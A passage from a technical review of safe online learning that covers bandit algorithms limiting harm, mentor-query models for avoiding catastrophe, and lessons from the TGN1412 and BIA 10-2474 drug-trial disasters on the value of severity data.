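The algorithm tries every action once. It then keeps optimistic estimates of each action's harm and reward, and takes the action with the highest optimistic reward among those that could plausibly be safe. It stops taking an unsafe action after a number of tries roughly proportional to log T divided by the square of the amount by which the action exceeds the limit. An action 0.05 above the limit may therefore need 100 times as many tries as one 0.5 above it, and cause ten times the total excess.

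Chen and colleagues compared their algorithm with others that limit average harm. In one simulation of 50,000 rounds, theirs took the unsafe action about 550 times, while the others took it at least 8,000 times. They also proved that any algorithm that learns well on all problems of this type must try unsafe actions a number of times that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (2022) applies the same optimistic approach to linear problems and reports much higher rewards than cautious methods, with a small increase in violations.

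These guarantees are meant for long runs. For the arthritis data, the main term of the bound on unsafe doses is 81 × ln T, which exceeds the number of patients in the trial until there are about 500. The algorithm also tries every dose once, including the highest, which rules it out for a first-in-human trial. SEEDA is ruled out for the same reason.

The algorithm can learn from yes-or-no reports or from any harm score between 0 and 1. A trial team could therefore grade toxicity and set the limit on the average score, although an average within the limit could still include a rare death.

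### Choosing a measure

All of these algorithms may take an unsafe action while they learn, so none of them is suitable when the harm should never happen. For other harms, the choice of algorithm depends mainly on whether a good result in one round makes up for a bad one in another, and on whether a large violation is worse than several small ones.

| Measure | What the learner must observe | What the guarantee covers | Effect of one very large violation | Where it could be acceptable |
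|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Usually the whole safety function; noisy readings are enough for Sridharan and Yoo's version | Total excess minus the margins of safe rounds | Safe rounds can cancel it | A recommender's spending on vouchers |
| Clipped sum | Usually the whole safety function | Total excess | It uses up part of the total, but the guarantee can still hold | Minutes of advertising above a recommender's daily limit |
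| Sum of squares | The whole safety function | Total of the squared excesses | It uses up far more of the total than several small violations | Notifications above a daily limit, where a flood is much worse than one extra |
| Violation rate (SAFE-BOCP) | Numeric readings, with a known bound on large errors if they are noisy | Share of rounds with a violation | It counts as one violation, whatever its size | Film recommendations that users may dislike; laboratory screening of compounds before human trials |
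| Penalty in every round | A noisy reward and a numeric or yes-or-no safety report for the action taken | Expected total penalty and expected number of unsafe actions | It adds its full excess, and good results elsewhere can't cancel it | A large later-stage trial of doses already known to be tolerable, with mild and reversible side effects |

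## Deciding what severity data are worth when harm is catastrophic or irreversible

Before a violation, the operator may have to decide whether to take an action that could cause severe harm in order to learn from the result. Once a violation has happened, the operator only has to decide whether to use what it revealed. These decisions need separate answers because data that are well worth using may not be worth risking anyone's health to obtain.

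### The value of a reading

A simple estimate of what severity data are worth is

value = number of later decisions that the data change × average gain from each change

The count should exclude changes that a yes-or-no report would also have caused. Suppose a dose in a trial proves too toxic. After a yes-or-no report, the investigators would go down one dose level. A numeric reading shows that the next level down is probably too toxic as well, so they go down two. If ten patients would otherwise have received the intermediate dose, and the lower dose reduces each patient's probability of a dose-limiting toxicity by 0.2, the reading prevents two such toxicities on average.

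If the violation has already happened, this value only has to outweigh the effort and expense of collecting and analysing the data. A blood test is a small burden compared with two severe side effects, so investigators should nearly always use the data.

Severity data have no value to a learner that cannot continue, because it has no later decisions to improve. If a drone breaks up while testing a sharp turn, it cannot use even an exact record of the stress on its wings. But that record may be worth more than the drone to its designers if they are about to build a thousand more.

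A patient's death is irreversible for the patient, but the trial can continue, and researchers can use the information to protect others. A recommender that drives a user to serious self-harm also continues to serve its other users. In both cases the formula adds up gains to other people, but none of those gains reach the person harmed. This is the same kind of offsetting that makes a plain sum a poor measure of harm.

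A violation that has not happened yet is worthwhile only if the value of its data exceeds the probability of the harm times its size. Catastrophic harm is by definition too large for later good results to make up for, so a system that knowingly causes it can't make a net gain. But later systems may also benefit from the data. Suppose a harm of 5,000 units destroys a system that could have gained at most 1,000 more. If a thousand later systems each gain 10 units from the data, the total gain is 10,000, and the violation seems worthwhile.

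Even where harm and reward can be measured in the same unit, this calculation is incomplete because it counts as a benefit of the violation information that a less harmful method might also provide. If a laboratory test could provide nine tenths of the benefit, the violation would add only 1,000 units, a fifth of the harm it causes.

Nobody can avoid all risk of catastrophe, since even the most carefully chosen first dose of a new drug carries some. A designer can keep the risk in each round very small, but the risks add up over many rounds.

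### A model that multiplies the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner whose only objective is to avoid irreparable harm. In each round, the learner observes a situation and chooses an action. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. Plaut and colleagues multiply these payoffs, where most learning theory would add them, because the product is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run.

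A payoff of 0.999 in every round gives an excellent average, but the product over 1,000 rounds is only about 0.37. A 99% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds requires a risk of no more than about 1 in 100,000 per round.

The learner never observes these payoffs. Plaut and colleagues argue that in reality people see only whether a catastrophe occurred, not how likely it was, although they may sometimes notice a close call. Counting catastrophes is an impractical way to estimate such small risks, because an operator would need about 300,000 rounds without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 100,000.

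The learner can instead ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. The learner's regret is the mentor's probability of getting through the run without a catastrophe minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want total regret to approach zero as runs get longer. They also want the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help to approach zero, so that it eventually works almost alone.

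To reuse the mentor's advice, the learner has to apply it to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If the learner is in situation x and does what the mentor would do in another situation x′, its probability of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a fixed number.

Even under this assumption, for any algorithm whose share of queries shrinks to zero, there are problems in which the mentor is perfectly safe and the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in a long enough run. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues place the situations on a line from 0 to 1 and divide it into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other is safe at the edges but slightly risky in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the perfectly safe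 action can differ from one section to the next without breaking the assumption, so a query in one section gives the learner no information about the others.

Suppose L is 1 and there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 queries. The learner can learn the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it takes the wrong action in about 450,000 rounds or more. The risk from a wrong action averages 1 in 40,000 and is never above 1 in 20,000, but the probability of finishing the run without a catastrophe is still only about 1 in 77,000.

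### When asking for help is enough

Plaut and colleagues obtain a positive result by also assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough for ordinary online learning to succeed. For some classes, the situations must also not be too concentrated in one place.

Suppose a system has to decide whether a spot on an X-ray needs a biopsy, with a radiologist as its mentor. The candidate policies are all the rules of the form "biopsy if the spot is larger than c millimetres", and the system gives each one a weight. In a small, randomly chosen share of cases, it asks the radiologist and lowers the weights of the candidates that disagree. In the other cases, it picks a candidate at random, favouring those with high weights. It takes the action that candidate proposes if the radiologist has already chosen the same action for a spot of nearly the same size, and otherwise asks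 the radiologist.

The weights limit how often the system makes a mistake, and the comparison with earlier cases limits how dangerous each mistake can be. If L is 0.01 per millimetre and the nearest matching case differs by 0.1 mm, going ahead adds at most 0.001 to the risk. For longer runs, the algorithm requires a closer match. Plaut and colleagues prove that its total regret and its share of queries both approach zero as runs get longer.

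In this model, an action does not change which situations the learner is judged on later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes that restriction and adds a reward for the learner to maximize. In its simplest example, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner has no advance information about which is which, and it cannot undo its choice.

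Some earlier measures of regret compare the learner with the best policy starting from the learner's current state. A learner stuck with low reward forever counts as successful under these measures, because no action could improve its reward. The 2025 paper compares the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an irreversible mistake counts against the learner in every later round.

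The proof builds on the earlier result. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and an algorithm's total extra risk compared with the mentor's is always at most r over T rounds, its expected loss of reward is at most (T + 1) × r. For 1,000 rounds and an r of 0.02, this limit is about 20, out of a maximum possible reward of 1,000. Since r approaches zero as runs get longer, the expected loss per round does too.

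The mentor's answers are the only feedback in both models, so neither algorithm uses any measurement of harm, and the formula above would give severity data a value of zero. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the 2025 model leaves out learning from bad experiences that are not catastrophic, such as serious food poisoning that makes someone more careful about food. Severity data could be most useful to a learner without a mentor when it is learning from such experiences.

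### Whether the mentor and the similarities can be trusted

The guarantees compare the learner with the mentor, so a learner that meets them may be no safer than the mentor. If a radiologist has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic error in each case, the probability of getting through 10,000 cases without one is 37%. A system that copied the radiologist perfectly would have zero regret and the same 37% chance. Plaut and colleagues think it may be better to avoid applications that lack a mentor who is almost always safe.

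The algorithm queries the mentor in unfamiliar situations, so the mentor also has to know what is safe in them. A human driver can usually take over from a robotic vehicle in unusual traffic, but nobody has the relevant experience with a new drug. SABRE's labels for actions that were not taken are of little use there for the same reason.

The similarity assumption is harder to check. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on X-rays, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a distance based on size alone would wrongly treat the spots as similar. They reply that a better description of the situations would place these spots far apart. The assumption would then hold in theory, but somebody would have to know about the jump before building the description, and the purpose of learning is to discover such jumps.

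The learner needs only the distance to the nearest relevant case, not the full description. But the proof requires this distance to be exact. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and note that building one remains a major open problem.

The number of queries also grows quickly with the number of features needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the 2025 bound allows queries in about 3% of a million rounds with one feature and about 53% with ten. Starting with a set of recorded cases could reduce the number of queries considerably, but the theory doesn't yet cover that.

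A severe but survivable violation can test both assumptions. If the system did what the mentor had recommended in a nearly identical case and someone was badly hurt, either the mentor was wrong or the cases were less alike than they seemed. The operator then has good reason to stop and follow the post-violation procedure described earlier.

### TGN1412

Two drug trials show how these assumptions can fail and how much the timing of information matters. TGN1412 was a laboratory-made antibody that strongly stimulated T cells, a type of immune cell. Its developer, TeGenero, hoped to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases with it. On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men in London took part in its first human trial. Six received the drug and two received a placebo.

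*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that six men each received 0.1 mg of the drug per kilogram of body weight. Each infusion took 3 to 6 minutes, and the infusions began 10 minutes apart. Five of the men had severe headaches within 50 to 90 minutes. The drug set off a rapid release of cytokines, proteins that drive inflammation, and within 12 to 16 hours all six were critically ill with damaged lungs and failing kidneys.

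All six survived, although two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days. One man lost fingers and toes, according to NIBSC, the UK institute that tests biological medicines, and all of them learned they might have health problems in the future.

According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the six men received the drug at 8:00, 8:20, 8:30, 8:40, 8:50 and 9:00. The shortest delay before a headache that Suntharalingam and colleagues recorded was 50 minutes. If the first man's headache began that soon, an immediate halt could have spared two people at most. If it began after the typical delay of an hour, the halt would have come just as the last man was due to receive the drug.

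The protocol required at least 14 days between groups. That wait did not protect the men in the first group, but it did protect the 24 people in the three later groups, whose planned doses were 5, 20 and 50 times as high.

The Royal Statistical Society recommends leaving enough time between volunteers for problems to emerge. One of its suggested designs treats people in pairs, giving one person the drug and the other a placebo. With six pairs treated a day apart, dosing the first group would have taken six days instead of a morning, and probably only one man would have been seriously ill.

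A yes-or-no report would have been enough to stop this trial if it had come in time, but the case also shows how much such a report can leave out. All six men on the drug had a reaction and neither man on the placebo did. The Royal Statistical Society calculated that a standard test on those counts gives a P-value of about 0.036, meaning that chance alone would produce so clear a split about 4% of the time. Another test gives 0.011. Everyone was far more certain that the drug was responsible than either figure would suggest.

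The report attributes the difference to two facts that the counts leave out. Reactions of this kind almost never happen to people on a placebo, and these began soon after the infusions. If the six men had developed mild headaches instead, the counts and P-values could have been the same, but the evidence against the drug would have been much weaker.

More exact severity data came too late to help anyone in the trial. The plan called for blood samples one and four hours after each dose to measure cytokines, but a private laboratory elsewhere was to analyse them, so the doctors treating the men did not have the results at once. A severity measurement can help even the person harmed if it arrives within hours, while the illness is still developing and the result can affect treatment.

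In monkeys, the drug had slightly raised the levels of two inflammatory cytokines within two hours. The review *TGN1412* concludes that this release should have prompted more caution, and that basing the starting dose on a fraction of the level that seemed harmless in animals proved dangerously wrong. According to The Scientist's *UK drug trial effects were unpredicted*, the head of the UK medicines regulator said that the effect in humans had not appeared in animals at much higher doses. One explanation, described in *Living in LALA land*, is that the drug's target occurs differently on the immune cells of humans and of these monkeys.

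Experts had also reviewed the plan. An immunologist, responding to the ethics committee on TeGenero's notepaper, described the risk of a clinically apparent cytokine release as low but not excluded. The regulator's medical assessor called the balance of benefit and risk favourable. In Plaut and colleagues' model, this case corresponds to a learner asking for help from mentors who do not know the answer.

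The British government set up an expert group, whose final report made 22 recommendations (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*). *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* (CORDIS) reports that, for trials of this type, the group wanted one person to receive the first dose, followed by enough time for any reaction to develop. From May 2006, the UK regulator also required an extra expert opinion before any first trial of such an antibody in people. In 2007, the European Medicines Agency issued a guideline on reducing the risks of first-in-human trials.

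### BIA 10-2474

Ten years later, a trial of the drug BIA 10-2474 in Rennes, France, went wrong after an apparently safe start. The drug blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down substances the body makes that resemble the active compounds in cannabis. Bial developed it to treat conditions such as chronic pain and anxiety.

*FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably* (Mallet, Dubray and Dualé, 2016) reports no serious adverse events among volunteers who took single doses of up to 100 mg, or among others in a study of how food affected the drug. In the next stage, volunteers took one dose a day for five or six days, and six people in the highest-dose group had serious adverse events. According to *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*, this group took 50 mg a day, and the harm was neurological. One volunteer went into a coma and died.

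Each 50 mg dose was only half of what earlier volunteers had tolerated, but after five days the total was 250 mg, more than anyone in the single-dose stage had taken. The same review describes a possible threshold effect that the earlier data had not predicted. If there was one, more precise readings at lower doses might not have helped, because a harm that appears only above a threshold leaves no trend below it to extrapolate. Whether two doses are "similar" also depends on how long people take them, which the daily dose does not show.

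Severity data could hardly have protected volunteers who all started their daily doses on the same day, because if harm takes five days to appear, they have all had about the same exposure by the time the first one falls ill. A one-day wait between volunteers, which would have worked well for TGN1412, would also have been too short. One or two volunteers would have had to complete the whole course, and an observation period afterwards, before the others started.

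Published accounts disagree about how much warning the animal studies gave. *Beyond Body Weight* says that the animals tolerated the drug adequately and that the toxicity was unique to humans at the doses given. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* says that several animals died while researchers were raising doses to find the highest tolerable one, and that animals became unsteady and weak at doses below the toxic level. Both accounts can be true if the investigators considered these effects acceptable because they occurred at high doses. But when a drug acts on the nervous system and makes animals unsteady at doses below the toxic level, that is a reason to raise the dose more slowly in people.

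After the disaster, companies and researchers halted all other trials of FAAH inhibitors, as *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* recounts. After nearly 18 months of investigation, US and European regulators concluded that blocking FAAH had not caused the harm. BIA 10-2474 had affected something else in the body. Hundreds of people had taken other FAAH inhibitors without similar effects.

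The cause of the harm mattered more than its extent for decisions about those other drugs. Even an exact measurement of the brain injuries could not have shown whether the danger lay in this one compound or in the whole class. In 2017 the European Medicines Agency revised its guideline, giving more attention to repeated-dose trials and the rules for stopping them.

### Substitutes for a severe violation

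Because a severe violation does so much harm, a designer should ask what else could provide the same information. Most alternatives work only if they involve the same cause of harm as the severe event.

Readings taken while the system is safe are the least harmful to collect, and no-violation algorithms already use them. But they may give no warning when harm begins abruptly, as it may have in the BIA 10-2474 drug trial. A clean record is also limited evidence of safety. Even if none of 60 volunteers has a serious reaction, the true probability of one could still be as high as about 5%.

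Researchers can give animals doses that would be unacceptable in people, but the two cases show that the results may not apply to people. With TGN1412, a small effect in monkeys corresponded to a life-threatening one in humans. The size of a reaction in animals is therefore a poor guide to its size in people, unless researchers have established how the two species differ.

An operator can simulate any number of catastrophes without hurting anyone. A simulated robot can fall down the stairs ten thousand times, with the exact force of each impact recorded. But a simulation contains only the dangers its designers thought of. A model of TGN1412 based on the monkeys' reactions would have predicted that the volunteers would not be harmed.

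Tests on human cells avoid some of these problems. *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* reports experiments done after the trial, in which researchers fixed the drug to surfaces in various ways and exposed human white blood cells to it. The cells released large amounts of cytokines. Such an experiment could have revealed the danger before the trial, but the researchers developed these new procedures because they already knew what had happened. The trial's data were valuable partly because they showed researchers which test to develop.

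Expert judgment can cover dangers that no data set contains, but experts' opinions are not independent of the other sources. The specialists who considered TGN1412 relied largely on the same animal studies as the company. If three experts all call an action safe because of one misleading experiment, their agreement adds little evidence that it is safe.

### Estimating severe harm from near misses

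A near miss is an event that almost caused harm, such as two cars passing through the same point half a second apart. Near misses are far more common than crashes. Traffic researchers estimate the number of crashes from near misses using extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values.

Suppose a camera at a junction measures the time between one car leaving a point and another arriving there. A gap of zero means a crash. The researcher keeps only the gaps below 1.5 seconds and calculates how far each falls below this threshold. The theory says that, for a strict enough threshold, these amounts approximately follow a curve of the form

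probability that the amount exceeds y = (1 + ky/s)^(−1/k)

Here s sets the scale and k sets the shape. When k is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/s). If k is positive, the probabilities fall slowly, so extreme events are relatively common. If k is negative, there is a largest possible value. To estimate the number of crashes, the researcher sets y to 1.5 seconds, the amount that brings the gap to zero, and multiplies the resulting probability by the number of near misses.

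Say the camera records 200 near misses in a month that fall below the threshold by 0.2 seconds on average. Each row of the table uses a curve with this average.

| Shape k | Estimated crashes per year |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.03, or one in about 39 years |
| 0 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 5.6 |

With 200 near misses, the standard error of k is about 0.07, which is too large to distinguish these curves reliably. The highest estimate is over 200 times the lowest. Quadrupling the number of near misses would halve the standard error, but it would take four months, and traffic may change in that time.

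A researcher can test an estimate against the number of crashes recorded at the same junction, but this is a weak test for a single junction. If the true rate is 1.3 crashes a year, three years of records will usually contain between one and seven crashes, which would also be consistent with several quite different estimates. Comparing many junctions is more informative, since a useful method should at least rank the dangerous ones above the safe ones.

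The method also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the near misses. This is reasonable when drivers see each other and misjudge the gap. But if most fatal crashes at the junction involve drunk drivers who ignore a red light late at night, near misses between sober commuters are a poor guide to them. Widening the lanes could even reduce near misses while making fatal crashes more frequent, if it encourages speeding at night.

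Even a correct estimate of crashes does not show how severe they are. The gap between two cars is zero whether they scrape each other at walking pace or collide at 80 km/h. The researcher would also need to record speeds and model how speed relates to injury.

Near misses in a drug trial have the same limitations. A moderate rise in liver enzymes can be an early sign of liver failure if the same process causes both, but it doesn't help predict a sudden allergic reaction. Similarly, a recommender's operator might count users who report one very bad night after using the app, but that count would not predict harm from a rare video that encourages a dangerous stunt.

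### Using severity data after the event

Data from a severe violation are worth keeping despite these weaknesses. Compensation depends on how badly each person was hurt, so the people harmed need an accurate record even if the system never runs again. The Royal Statistical Society recommends insurance for every healthy volunteer in a first-in-human study, and an insurer can't settle a claim fairly from a yes-or-no report.

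Investigators can also use the data to redesign other trials. After TGN1412, the UK regulator identified six first-in-human studies that were approved or awaiting approval but had not started, and all six sponsors agreed to suspend them until experts had given advice. These suspensions are later decisions of the kind that the formula counts, and other companies made them. Data that a company keeps secret can improve only its own decisions, so the Royal Statistical Society recommends that regulators help companies share data on serious reactions.

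However, severe events are so rare that statistics based on their size are unstable. Suppose 999 patients each suffer 1 unit of harm and one suffers 10,000. The average is about 11 units with that patient and 1 without, so an estimate from a trial of 100 of these patients would usually be far too low and occasionally far too high. Reporting the worst cases individually is safer than letting them determine an average.

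The toxicity grades described earlier would not separate such cases well. All six men in the TGN1412 trial would probably have received the same grade, since each had a life-threatening reaction. But they spent between 4 and 21 days in intensive care, and their lasting injuries differed widely.

A finer scale may not be enough if doctors use it only once. Suntharalingam and colleagues report each man's score on a standard measure of how ill patients are when they enter intensive care. Two of the men scored 18 out of a possible 71, but one left intensive care after 5 days and the other after 21. Only follow-up over months or years can show which injuries remain.

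A record of severity at one dose is not enough to set a new limit. All six men received 0.1 mg per kilogram, and their reactions showed that this was much too high. The reactions could not show whether a tenth or a thousandth of that dose would have been safe, because nobody had received a lower one. Repeating the violation at several doses would be indefensible, so a developer who wanted to try the drug again would have to use tests on human cells to look for a safer starting dose.
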